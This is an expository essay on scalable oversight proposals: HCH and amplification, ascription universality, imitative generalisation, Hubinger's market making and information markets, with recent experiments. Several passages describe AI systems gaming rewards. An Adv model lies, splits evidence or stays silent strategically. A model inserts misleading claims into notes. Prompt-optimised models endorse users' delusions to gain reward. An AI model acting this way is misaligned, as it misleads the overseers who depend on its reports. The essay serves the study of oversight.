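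Two studies in 2026 tested splitting questions with people in the loop. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident and had it split each one, answer the parts it was confident about, pass the rest to a person, and combine the answers. Compared with unaided people, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories and articles, 18 on very hard academic questions, and 10 on factual questions that needed a search. The samples were small, with only about 15 academic questions. Accuracy did not improve on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model split up the subject matter of the conversation instead of the question of whether the speaker was being deceptive. Deception may show mainly in how the parts of a conversation fit together, which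 would make it another case of weak clues.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a repeated version with Gemini on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight. The majority answer of three people was right 64.5% of the time with the method and 62.5% without it. But on the questions Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The model usually filled in the answers to the subquestions beforehand, so people mostly reviewed its work. In one set of questions, it supplied answers to 96% of the parts. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause, but the pattern suggests that people's assisted beliefs moved towards the model's opinion whether or not the evidence supported it.

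In both studies, the model decided how to split the question and combine the answers. In amplification the person does both, at least at the start, because her choices define what counts as a good answer. The studies are therefore a better guide to how people use subanswers than to how well they would split questions themselves.

### Questions that go round in a circle

HCH may not have a single answer, even for one person and one question. Suppose someone has to work out 100 + 100, finds it too hard, and asks the machine for 2 × 100. The copy who receives that question finds it too hard as well, and asks for 100 + 100. The equation that defines HCH then requires only that

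$$A(100+100) = A(2 \times 100).$$

Any number satisfies this. If X has learned to answer 150 to both questions, the human with X's help will also answer 150, so further training won't change X's answers.

Limiting the number of levels makes the tree finite but does not correct the answer. With three levels, the last person receives 100 + 100 and has nobody to ask. If she guesses 150, the two people above her pass that answer up, and the same would happen with 3,001 levels.

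A circle like this cannot arise if every subquestion is smaller than the question it came from, on some measure that cannot keep shrinking forever, and people answer the smallest questions without help. Those answers determine the answers one step up, and so on until the top question has a unique answer. If people sometimes answer the same question differently, this process determines the probabilities of their answers instead. The top answer can still be wrong if someone along the way makes a mistake.

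Many ordinary questions, unlike arithmetic problems, have no natural measure of size. The officer might judge the update by asking a copy whether the supplier is trustworthy, and the copy might judge the supplier by asking whether its updates are safe. Neither question is smaller than the other, so the questions can go in a circle. People could pass down the list of questions already asked so that a copy would notice the circle, but the list grows with every level and each copy has only a little time to read.

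Breaking the condition does not always lead to a wrong answer. In the 2018 task of finding the shortest route through a network, the program sometimes asked X the same question it was trying to answer. It then tested X's reply against the connections in the network, and often compared it with a randomly chosen alternative. The program could find better answers than X's because it had these checks, which the people passing 150 up the tree lacked.

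### Knowing at least as much as the model

If an AI system copies a passage from an obscure book into a story, an overseer who has never seen the book will reward the story for its originality. Informed oversight is the problem of supervising a system that knows something its overseer does not, and amplification is one proposed solution. An amplified overseer should know about the book if the system does. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to say exactly what this requires.

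The obvious requirement, that the overseer's beliefs be more accurate than the system's on every quantity, is too strict, because even a better-informed person can fail it. The officer failed it if the update was flawed and news of the safeguard moved her from 0.4 to 0.2. Learning a true fact will almost always move a person the wrong way on some question.

Christiano therefore defines being better informed from the point of view of a third party, here the officer. Let 𝔼 stand for her expectations, 𝔼¹ for those of the amplified overseer and 𝔼² for those of the system. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² from her point of view if, for every bounded quantity Y and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

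$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}^1[Y] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\right].$$

Let Y be 1 if the update is flawed and 0 if it is sound. If the officer learns that the overseer's probability is 0.2 and the system's is 0.7, she should adopt 0.2 as her own. Whatever else she finds out about the system's beliefs, she should assume the overseer has already taken it into account.

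Suppose the overseer rewards each action by how good it expects the action to be, and the system picks the one with the higher reward. If the officer knows this, dominance implies that she too should expect that action to be better, even after learning what the system believes. The overseer's answer is then the one the officer would reach if she learned all of the system's beliefs, though it may still be false. In that sense dominance closes the gap, but with the system's beliefs in place of the raw evidence in K.

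To apply the definition, Christiano has to ascribe beliefs to both the overseer and the system, C. He asks the overseer what it believes. C may not answer honestly, so he allows any reasonable method of inferring its beliefs, such as watching a chess program's moves and working out what it must believe if it is trying to win. Some system will always be too sophisticated for a fixed overseer, so he lets the overseer's resources grow with C's complexity and writes A[C] for the resulting overseer. A family of overseers is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. In the practical version, the overseer can also inspect C, for example by looking inside it during training.

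Much of this remains informal. Christiano has no exact test for a "reasonable" method, beyond requiring that the method not do the hard work itself. The definition also depends on who is judging. If the officer has just thought of a random number, the overseer cannot know it, and the equation fails for that number. More seriously, an overseer that Google's engineers have reason to trust may not satisfy a user who knows things the engineers don't. Christiano hopes for a definition based on justified belief that would avoid this, but sees no promising way to find one.

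Nobody has proved that HCH is ascription universal. Christiano doubts that it could be if the people in the tree can receive any input, because some inputs might make them behave badly. Restricting the inputs would protect them, but would also stop them from using knowledge that they can apply only when they see a lot at once. He thinks the practical versions will need additional mechanisms in any case.

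The hardest systems for HCH to dominate are those whose reasoning works although no one can explain why. If a system deduces its predictions from a list of rules, HCH can follow the deductions, see that the rules fit past data, and come to trust them. But a system might instead predict the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers and reading off one entry. HCH can learn from the system's record that this entry is reliable, but to know everything the system knows, it must also work out what the other entries mean by searching for an interpretation that explains them. Christiano hopes that this search is not much harder than the one that produced the system, though he calls his argument for this speculative.

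Alex Zhu, in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, doubts that a tree of people could match a theorem-proving system that reasoned like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for sudden insights. Later mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's results step by step, but people who can check a result may not be able to find it. One reader replied that the stories exaggerate, and that an experienced mathematician could see the key step in one of his best-known solutions within a minute. Another was more worried about Christiano's assumption that HCH can know what a system knows using only a fixed multiple of the resources needed to run that system, since working out why an opaque system succeeds might take far more. A reply suggested that HCH could flag as suspect anything it fails to understand with the resources it has. This would be safer, but the overseer would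 also reject sound reasoning that nobody has managed to explain.

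## Imitative generalisation and the human's prior

Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may know that it usually helps to start from energy instead of forces, but have no argument for this beyond experience. Defending such a claim in a debate takes a lot of work, because the debaters have to go back through the old problems each time it comes up. Barnes used this example to motivate imitative generalisation in an interview on the AI risk research podcast AXRP (2021). In this scheme, developers go through the data once and distil it into notes that people can use for every later question.

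The idea comes from Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*. Of all the oversight proposals, it aims most literally at a human's posterior.

### Why the model's own prior is a problem

Suppose a company has records of a million past software updates and knows which ones were flawed. It wants predictions for next year's updates, some of which will be of new kinds. The usual method is to train a neural network on the records and apply it to the new updates. Many networks would fit the records equally well but make different predictions about the new kinds. The network the company gets depends on details of the training, such as whether it favours small weights. Christiano treats the tendency of training to favour some networks over others as the network's prior, and thinks it is very far from what a person would believe after updating on the same records.

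Where the company's records contain mistakes, training also favours a network that predicts what the labellers would write over one that honestly predicts flaws. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition of Christiano's idea, adds that giving whatever answer looks best to the overseer may be easier to learn than giving an accurate one.

Nobody can read a million records. If there were only a few hundred, the company could avoid all this by hiring someone to read them and forecast the new cases. If there were too many new cases for one person, she could forecast a random sample, and a network could learn from her forecasts to imitate her on the rest. The network would still have its own prior, but that would matter much less because the training questions and the remaining questions would come from the same pool.

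### Searching for notes

Christiano's solution is to search for a body of notes, z, that the person takes as given when she makes a forecast. It might contain a few trends, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The procedure has four steps:

1. The person judges how plausible a candidate z is before she looks at any records.
2. She sees one record at a time and judges how likely its outcome would be if z were true.
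3. A search program looks for the z that does best on both counts together.
4. She uses the winning notes to answer a sample of the new questions, and a model learns to imitate her answers.

In symbols, the third step finds

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big],$$

where D is the set of records, x describes a case, y is its outcome, and P_H is the human's probability. Adding up the logarithms assumes that the records are independent once z is given. The search tries far too many candidates for anyone to score them all, so models that imitate the human supply most of the scores. Barnes would also let people compare two sets of notes instead of putting a number on each.

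In Barnes's example, people who know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like must label photographs of dogs by breed. In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow. One candidate z describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is a rule to write "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is mostly white. Both give the right labels on these photographs, so the likelihoods don't favour either. A network might easily learn the second rule, but people find it absurd as an account of a breed. The first candidate therefore has the higher prior and is chosen, and a labeller who uses its description will recognise a husky on grass.

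Data can also outweigh the prior. Suppose the security officer is choosing between two sets of notes about what causes flaws. The main cause is inexperienced programmers according to z₁ and haste according to z₂. She favours z₁ by 9 to 1, but the outcome of each of 20 past updates is 1.5 times as likely under z₂ as under z₁. The likelihood ratio for all 20 is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325 to 1 in favour of z₂, and dividing by 9 gives posterior odds of about 370 to 1 for z₂. She reaches these odds without considering more than one update at a time.

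### One best set of notes or a full posterior

A Bayesian would forecast under each z and average the forecasts, weighting each by the posterior probability of its z, rather than rely on a single z. Suppose a newcomer who was in no hurry wrote the next update, which has a 0.9 chance of a flaw under z₁ and a 0.2 chance under z₂.

| Past updates seen | Odds of z₁ to z₂ | Forecast from the best notes | Forecast from the full posterior |
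|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 1 to 1.3 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1 to 6.4 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1 to 370 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The sixth update moves the full posterior's forecast by 0.07 but lowers the other forecast from 0.9 to 0.2. After 20 updates the two agree. They may take longer to agree when there are thousands of candidates. If the best z has a posterior probability of 2% and 98 others have 1% each, the chance of a flaw could be 0.2 under the best z and 0.9 under all the others. The full posterior's forecast would then be 0.89.

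Christiano and Barnes both say that they do not mean z to be a single hypothesis. The notes can express uncertainty themselves, for example by giving a range for how fast a disease spreads. So z stands for a distribution q over hypotheses h, and a penalty for moving away from the human's prior p replaces the log prior. The search then maximises

$$\sum_h q(h)\,\log P(D \mid h) \;-\; \sum_h q(h)\,\log\frac{q(h)}{p(h)}.$$

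If q can be any distribution, the maximum is exactly the Bayesian posterior. But the first term averages the log probabilities under the separate hypotheses. A person reading notes that give weight to two hypotheses will more naturally average the probabilities themselves, which can lead the search away from the posterior. Suppose her prior odds between z₁ and z₂ are 9 to 1. z₁ gives a probability of 0.9 to the outcomes in half the records and 0.1 to those in the other half, and z₂ does the reverse. The records favour neither hypothesis, so her posterior odds should stay at 9 to 1. But notes that weight the two equally give every outcome a probability of 0.5, and after a few records they score better than notes that keep the 9 to 1 weighting.

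*Notes on Learning the Prior* says it is somewhat unclear what Christiano intended, and argues that every concrete account of the method so far amounts to choosing the single most probable z.

### Notes that people can use

A person has to be able to apply the notes, but text may be a poor medium for much of what a network learns. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the dogs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to find edges and shapes from the values of individual pixels. People at least understand vision well, but it is much less clear how anyone would write usable instructions for predicting how proteins fold. Christiano also concedes that a person who reads the notes would not forecast as well as one who had spent years practising on the data.

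These losses matter because of a rival z that Barnes describes in the AXRP interview, which just instructs the person to copy the output of a big neural network. This z fits the data very well, and it brings back the original problem, because nobody knows how the network will behave on new questions. The human prior is supposed to count against it, but enough data will outweigh any fixed penalty if the network predicts even slightly better than the best readable notes. If the network makes each outcome just 1% likelier than the notes do, its advantage over 10,000 records is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ to 1. The person would prefer the notes only if they had initially found them more than 10⁴³ times as plausible as "trust the network", or if the notes predicted about as well as the network.

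Barnes suggests making z a neural network with written annotations, and searching for the weights and annotations together. One annotation might label a part of the network as a detector of pointed ears. If that part really detects boats, people who rely on the annotation will mislabel dogs and the score will fall. Labelling a snow detector "husky" would not lower the score, since all the huskies in the training data are on snow. But a person who saw that the detector used no information about ears, tail or fur would find the label implausible.

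This resembles Chris Olah's idea of microscope AI, in which people study the inside of a trained network to learn what it knows and never use the network itself. Christiano came to a similar view. He first imagined z as a text far larger than the network, which another model would produce on demand. About a year later, he wrote in a comment that z would probably have to reflect the network's structure and be about the same size.

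### The prior of a very long text

If z is the size of a library, the person needs help from amplification or debate to use it. Forecasting may still be manageable, since two AI systems could debate what z implies about a particular update and quote only the relevant passages. Assessing the prior is harder because it concerns everything in z at once.

Suppose z contains 1,000 statements and the officer is 99% sure of each. If the statements are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If they are either all true or all false, the probability is 0.99. It therefore depends on how the statements are related, and she can think about only a few of them at a time.

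Psychologists have measured some human priors. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) lists several, including people's expectations about how long men live, how much films earn and how long cakes take to bake. These experiments used chains of guesses. For example, a person is told how much a film has earned so far and guesses its final total, and the next amount in the chain is a random number below that guess. After enough rounds, the guesses reflect the prior more than the first amount. But each of these priors covers one or two numbers, not a library of connected claims.

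Irving, Rohin Shah and Hubinger took up the problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), which, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, asks whether a person could judge small groups of statements and build the prior for the whole set from those judgements. This would be possible if each statement depended on only a few others, but Irving gives a reason to doubt that. A language model can typically turn any point in an internal space into a sentence, and nearby points give similar sentences. One can therefore move in tiny steps from "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" to "ripe tomatoes are usually red". Each sentence along the way is closely related to its many neighbours, and no natural line separates related sentences from unrelated ones.

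In an earlier experiment along these lines, Bowman and colleagues generated mostly grammatical sentences, but "i can't do it" came immediately before "i can do it". If z contains both, the probability that all of z is true is zero.

Irving suggested assuming that the judgements about groups of some fixed size n determine the whole. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be literally true. In a version of its argument, the statements are "the roll is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4". Any two of them are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true with the same probability. If the third statement is "it is 2 or 3" instead, each pair still has probability 1/4, but all three cannot be true. A dishonest debater could therefore give accurate probabilities for the pairs and still mislead the judge about all three together.

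The assumption might still be good enough if researchers understood when it fails and could allow a margin for error. In a reply to the *Notes*, Irving said such a scheme could be kept safe if either the error from the assumption is smaller than the safety margin or some other method can restrict the AI to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

### What a strong search might find

The search keeps whichever z scores highest, so it favours candidates whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose a million candidates are equally good, and the human's log prior for each one is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's error will be about 4.9, which makes it look about 130 times more plausible than it should. Systematic errors could be worse. For example, if people believe anything that sounds like a textbook, a strong search will find notes written in that style.

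The records correct some of this, since a false rule about huskies leads to wrong labels. But they can't correct a false claim that matters only for the new questions. If the company has just changed suppliers, the sentence "the new supplier's updates are always sound" makes no difference to how well z fits the old records, so only the officer's prior counts against it. Adding the sentence would not improve the score in an ordinary search, but an AI system with aims of its own could include it and lower the score only slightly.

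In a comment on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner worried that z might carry hidden patterns that mean something to the model but nothing to a person. Christiano replied that the model only learns to predict what the human would answer, so z can improve the score only by helping her. That removes the incentive to hide a code in z that she can't read, but it doesn't help if z misleads her.

The last step can also miss rare failures. Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N further questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers on the N training questions, and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality, and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

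### The closest experiment so far

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. In the AXRP interview, Barnes said the researchers had no version in mind that seemed likely to work. A reader who noticed that a 2026 experiment resembled imitative generalisation called the older idea promising, but knew of no empirical work on it.

That experiment, from *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026), searched for written instructions that would increase a language model's reward. One model carried out a task using the current instructions. Another rewrote the instructions after seeing the answers and their rewards, and the search kept the best versions. All three tasks had a flaw that a model could exploit. In one, the model got more reward by agreeing with the delusions of trusting users. When the instructions led to frequent cheating, they usually described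 it in plain English. Models that learned to cheat through ordinary reinforcement learning mentioned it less reliably in their written reasoning. Removing the passages about cheating from the instructions generally reduced cheating and improved performance on the intended task.

In two of the three tasks, Biddulph and colleagues found no readable instructions that matched the reward from reinforcement learning. Some readable instructions also had effects that were hard to see from the text. Even with the main description of the cheating removed, an instruction to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" still tended to make the model endorse users' delusions.

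A person scoring z for plausibility could easily miss a line like that. The experiment did not test whether people would miss it, because a language model followed the instructions and the search used no human prior.

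## Market making on the judge's future opinion

Imitative generalisation searches for notes and keeps the ones people rate highest, but it has no step for finding flaws in them. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger uses a second AI system for this. One model, M, predicts what the judge will think at the end of the procedure. The other, Adv (short for "adversary"), looks for text that will change M's prediction.

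### Two models and two losses

For a yes-or-no question, training repeats the following steps:

1. M reads the question and predicts the probability that the judge will end with, p_t.
2. Adv writes an argument. It may query M first, to see how M would react to different arguments.
3. M reads the argument and predicts again.
4. When the predictions stop moving, or after a set number of rounds, the judge reads all the arguments and gives her own probability, p*.

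The losses in round t are

$$L_{M,t} = -p^*\log p_t-(1-p^*)\log(1-p_t), \qquad L_{\mathrm{Adv},t} = -\left|p_{t+1}-p_t\right|.$$

M does best by predicting the judge's final opinion, p*, exactly. Adv does best by moving M's next prediction as far as it can from the current one, in either direction. In the last round, p* replaces the next prediction.

Suppose M starts out knowing how the security officer thinks but nothing about the code. A first attempt might go like this:

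| Round | M's prediction | Adv's argument | Shift it causes | M's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | The update handles passwords in an odd way | 0.30 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.40 | There is a safeguard around the password routine | 0.20 | 0.592 |
| 3 | 0.20 | The supplier has a good name, which she had already allowed for | 0 | 0.500 |

The officer reads all three arguments and ends at 0.2. M would have lost less by predicting 0.2 every time. If M can read the code and is trained on enough updates, it may learn to do that. Its prediction would then stay at 0.2 even after Adv raised the password routine, because it would already account for the safeguard coming up as well. Nothing Adv could add would move the prediction. The developers then discard Adv, and the officer queries M alone, which outputs 0.2 without showing her any arguments. That is her full-information posterior, so the gap is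 zero.

### Why a stable price might mean something

The name comes from prediction markets, which treat the price p of a one-dollar share in a statement as its probability, as logical induction does. Suppose a trader with a small budget B can do something that changes this probability to p_a. She can buy shares that pay if the statement is true or shares that pay if it is false, so her expected return is

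$$B\cdot\max\left(\frac{p_a}{p},\;\frac{1-p_a}{1-p}\right).$$

The trader makes more the further p_a is from p. At a price of 0.5, raising the probability to 0.8 turns $100 into an expected $160, and so does lowering it to 0.2. If the price holds steady while traders like her look for ways to profit like this, it should already reflect everything they could do.

Hubinger applies this to the officer's future opinion, with arguments as the actions that change it. A stable price is then a forecast of what she would think after hearing every argument that could sway her. He expects this to explore more positions than a debate, which presents the best case for only two. The analogy is imperfect because the procedure stops after some number of rounds, but the reasoning about prices assumes that traders have tried every action that could move the price.

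### Why Adv must not plan ahead

An earlier proposal by Katja Grace, *how to buy a truth from a liar*, has a similar structure. You want the answer to a yes-or-no question from someone knowledgeable whom you don't trust. You can check that each piece of evidence is real, but not whether the liar has left something out. So you pay the liar each time you change your mind. Once the liar has made as much money as possible, you must hold the conclusion that all the evidence supports, because otherwise revealing the rest would earn one more payment. To keep yourself from hiding a change of mind, you commit to acting on your stated belief when time runs out.

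According to Hubinger, Christiano considered this scheme and gave up on it because the liar can profit by splitting the information into small pieces. Market making has the same problem if Adv cares about later rounds. Suppose there are four independent findings, two that suggest a flaw and two that suggest a sound update, each worth 2 in log-odds. The officer starts at 0.5, and M predicts whatever she would think of the evidence so far. An Adv that cares only about the present round shows both findings of a flaw at once, which moves the prediction to 0.98, and then both of the others, which moves it back. The total movement is 0.96. An Adv that plans ahead alternates between the two sides, one finding at a time. Each step then moves the prediction by only 0.38, but the four steps add up to 1.52. After two rounds, the planner has shown her only half the evidence. (Splitting up evidence that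 all points the same way gains nothing under this loss, because the small movements add up to the large one.)

Adv therefore has to be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only its reward in the present step. M has to be myopic too, because otherwise it might produce forecasts that come true because it made them. Hubinger proposes that the officer, with M's help, estimate the probability that each model is not myopic and add a penalty to that model's loss.

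He suspects that this is easier to check than the corresponding requirement in debate. A good debater plans several moves ahead within a debate but should not plan for the next one, so an inspector would have to tell whether a plan extends beyond the current debate. In market making, the inspector can treat any planning across steps as a warning sign.

### Opinions that settle too soon

If no argument can move the officer, she may simply have heard everything relevant. But opinions can also stop moving for other reasons.

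One reader of the proposal imagined a first message that persuades the judge of something false and also persuades her to read nothing else. The prediction would then stay the same in every later round, and Adv would have earned a large reward in the first. Another reader suggested a message telling the judge to run out of the room.

A sensible judge can also be impossible to persuade. *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) describes someone who hears an argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, agrees that it makes complete sense, and refuses to change his mind. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then by Bayes' rule he should ignore how convincing an argument sounds. An officer who cannot check any of Adv's statements may be in the same position, with a likelihood ratio of 1 for everything she reads. M then predicts 0.1, and nothing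 Adv writes changes this. M's forecast of her opinion is exactly right, but her opinion is still 0.1 away from her full-information posterior.

Hubinger accepts that a false argument might persuade the judge more than any true one, even after the judge has heard all the replies. His partial remedy is to attach to each argument a copy of Adv as it was when it wrote that argument. If Adv moves the prediction from 0.2 to 0.7 with a lie, then in the next round it can question the copy, expose the lie and earn 0.5 for moving the prediction back. Once M's predictions account for this, lying no longer moves them. The remedy works only for lies that Adv can expose and the judge then recognises.

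Some opinions also take too long to settle. A reader asked how M would handle the question "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" if the judge were an educated person in 1690. People still disagree about the answer. With a fixed number of rounds, M would learn to predict whatever the judge happened to think after the last round. Hubinger would stop only when the predictions converge, but said he could not tell how M would handle a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training.

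### What the judge can learn from a short transcript

Rohin Shah argued that market making needs far longer transcripts than debate. Suppose, as in Demski's example, that the judge wants the sum of N numbers but can add only two at a time. Debaters can keep halving the list, as they did when counting primes, so the transcript grows with log N. For 1,024 numbers, that takes ten rounds. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust Adv's figure for half the list, so she has to follow all 1,023 additions. She has to reach the right answer from what she has read, while a debate judge only has to decide which of two claims is better. Shah compared this to the difference between PSPACE, the complexity class debate reaches in theory, and NP.

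Hubinger replied that Adv could cite M's own answers to smaller questions. Suppose M gives 5,000 as the total but, when asked about the two halves, answers 2,600 and 2,500. Adv points this out and the judge changes her answer to 5,100, which makes M's prediction wrong. If the judge listens only to arguments of this kind, Adv can always do this unless M's answers agree all the way down to single numbers, which she can check. All of M's answers are then correct, and it can give the right total immediately. Hubinger extended this argument to conclude that market making could in theory handle any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle in finite time.

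Getting M to that point is harder because, as another participant noted, the argument assumes that M already answers all the smaller questions correctly. If M is wrong about one half of the list, citing that answer moves the judge away from the correct total, and training penalises M for predicting the correct total. The total of 1,024 numbers depends on 2,046 smaller answers. If M gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently, it has about a 13% chance of getting them all right.

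Shah worried that citations could be circular, as questions can be in amplification. M might cite 2 + 5 = 8 to support 8 − 5 = 2, and cite 8 − 5 = 2 to support 2 + 5 = 8. A judge who can check the algebra but not the sums would find nothing wrong. Hubinger thought a judge could in principle prevent this, as in amplification, by requiring each question to be smaller than the last. Shah doubted that people could do this in practice. He allowed that the problem might not matter, because there are usually many ways to argue for a true answer and M would have to be wrong in a consistent way about all of them. He also thought debate handles short circles better, because the whole circle appears in the transcript and the opponent can point to it.

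### When silence pays

Shah also doubted that the predictions would settle on the honest answer. They never settle if, whatever answer M gives, even the true one, Adv can say something that leads the judge to another. For example, if a list of 100 numbers adds up to about 1,000, Adv can say that it picked two at random and got 20 and 30, which suggests a total of 2,500. Hubinger answered that Adv stops being rewarded for such tricks if some later argument undoes them. Shah replied that this works only if all the necessary arguments fit in the transcript.

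In his example, a judge wants to know how many of N coins landed heads. M and Adv can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time. She estimates the total by counting the heads she has seen and adding half the number of coins she has not seen. Suppose 700 of 1,000 coins are heads and there are 100 rounds. If Adv shows her a random new coin each round, her estimate will end up near 520, so M should predict roughly that, although she would say 700 if she saw all the coins. Each new coin also shifts M's prediction slightly, so Adv keeps earning rewards.

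In the outcome Hubinger hopes for, M gives the true number immediately and Adv earns nothing. Shah argued that Adv could do better by randomly choosing in each round whether to show a coin or say nothing. M could then never predict with certainty how much the judge would see.

The officer's case has the same difficulty. Suppose she has heard about the odd password routine, Adv has not yet mentioned the safeguard, and one round remains. If M predicts 0.2, Adv gains by saying nothing, because the officer then ends at 0.4. If M predicts 0.4, Adv gains by mentioning the safeguard, which brings her to 0.2. In the only equilibrium, Adv mentions it half the time and M predicts 0.3. M's prediction is then correct on average, but the officer never ends at 0.3, and it is 0.1 away from her full-information posterior.

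Hubinger objected that an Adv which randomises to stay unpredictable to M is not myopic in his sense, because it considers how its own policy affects M's earlier predictions. He wants an Adv that treats M as fixed and picks the best message for the present step. Shah asked how anyone would train such a model, and guessed that the coin procedure would fail to reach the truth even with unlimited data. Hubinger proposed using a training method that gives no incentive to look further ahead and also inspecting the model's internals, though he said it was quite unknown whether this would work.

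However, Hubinger's definition does not seem to help the officer. In the last round, Adv can take M's prediction as given and still gain by doing whatever M did not predict. Making the number of rounds uncertain would help M only if Adv still had an incentive to mention the safeguard before the end.

### Experiments with language models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) built a toy version that used openly available language models for both roles and omitted the training step. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) ran a simplified version on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. In each run, the same model acted as both M and Adv. M gave an answer with reasons and a probability, Adv wrote one sentence to push the probability up or down, and M answered again. The run ended after ten answers, or earlier if the last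 three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another.

The questions came from five datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), CommonsenseQA 2.0 (everyday knowledge), Scruples (ethical dilemmas from online forums), and the commonsense morality and justice parts of ETHICS. The baseline was M's first answer, before any output from Adv. The table gives the average change in accuracy from this baseline to M's last answer, in percentage points.

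| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS commonsense | ETHICS justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen (7) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on the justice questions, and Llama 70B gained 17 on TruthfulQA, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models gain most because they can follow the arguments but are still unsure enough to change their answers. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger improvement over its own starting point.

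Some of the gain may come from repeated attempts rather than from the market, since M had up to ten tries at each question and the baseline had one. A fairer comparison would let M reconsider the same number of times without hearing from Adv.

Gho and colleagues scored M's answers against a key, which shows whether M moved towards the truth but not whether it moved towards what a judge would conclude with more information. M answered each question itself, and there was no separate judge whose final opinion it had to forecast. Adv was the same model, so it had no evidence that M lacked.

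The stopping rule was also loose enough to end a run while M's probability was still changing. Successive probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, for example, count as an equilibrium, even though the answer has switched from yes to no. Because the prompt instructed Adv not to make anything up, the results are only weak evidence of how M would perform against an Adv that had learned to lie.

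## Paying for information the judge may inspect first

In market making, Adv earns its reward by moving a prediction, whether or not that helps the judge. A scheme could instead pay an AI system according to how much its information improves her decision. But a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until she has read it, and by then she has no reason to pay for it.

### The buyer's inspection paradox

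Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer who learns enough to value a piece of information has "in effect acquired it without cost". He expected buyers to use cruder guides, such as the past value of similar information, and so to buy too little information and often the wrong items. Marshall Van Alstyne later named this problem the buyer's inspection paradox.

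Leppälä replies, in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, that a buyer can know in advance whether information would be relevant, but doesn't know whether the seller has it and will disclose it reliably. The security officer, for example, knows that a list of flaws in the update would be useful, but not whether the seller has found all the flaws and will hand over the full list.

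The paradox would disappear if a buyer could read the information and then forget it unless she paid. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) models this with an imaginary pill. In one example, an American agent wants to sell the KGB a list of names. The KGB won't buy the list without verifying it, but won't pay once it has read the names. They could trade if the KGB's buyer could take a pill that erased the names from his memory unless he paid, and the seller could see him take it.

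A language model needs no pill. Its user can show one copy the text, ask whether to buy it, and discard that copy's memory of the exchange. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market on this idea and called it the Information Bazaar. (The conference version is *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models* (Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues, 2024).)

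The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models. Rahaman and colleagues had a model write questions that particular passages answered, and kept the 110 best. For each question, a buyer agent with a budget asked for offers, and vendor agents replied with whole passages and their prices. The buyer agent ranked the offers, considered the top three and chose which to buy. It retained only the passages it bought and had to write its answer from them.

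Buyers made better purchases when they could inspect passages first. With Llama 2, they bought only the passage the question was based on 18% more often than when they could see only titles. The increase was 17% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-3.5. Much of the change with Llama 2 came from buyers no longer buying other passages alongside the right one. Answers improved with larger budgets, and inspection gave better answers for the same spending. Without inspection, answers stopped improving at about $50 of simulated money.

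GPT-4 judged the answers. In a sample of 50 verdicts, it agreed with two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Rahaman and colleagues did not compare the answers with those of a buyer who had read all 725 papers, so the results show that inspection helps, but not how much of the gap to that buyer's answers it closes.

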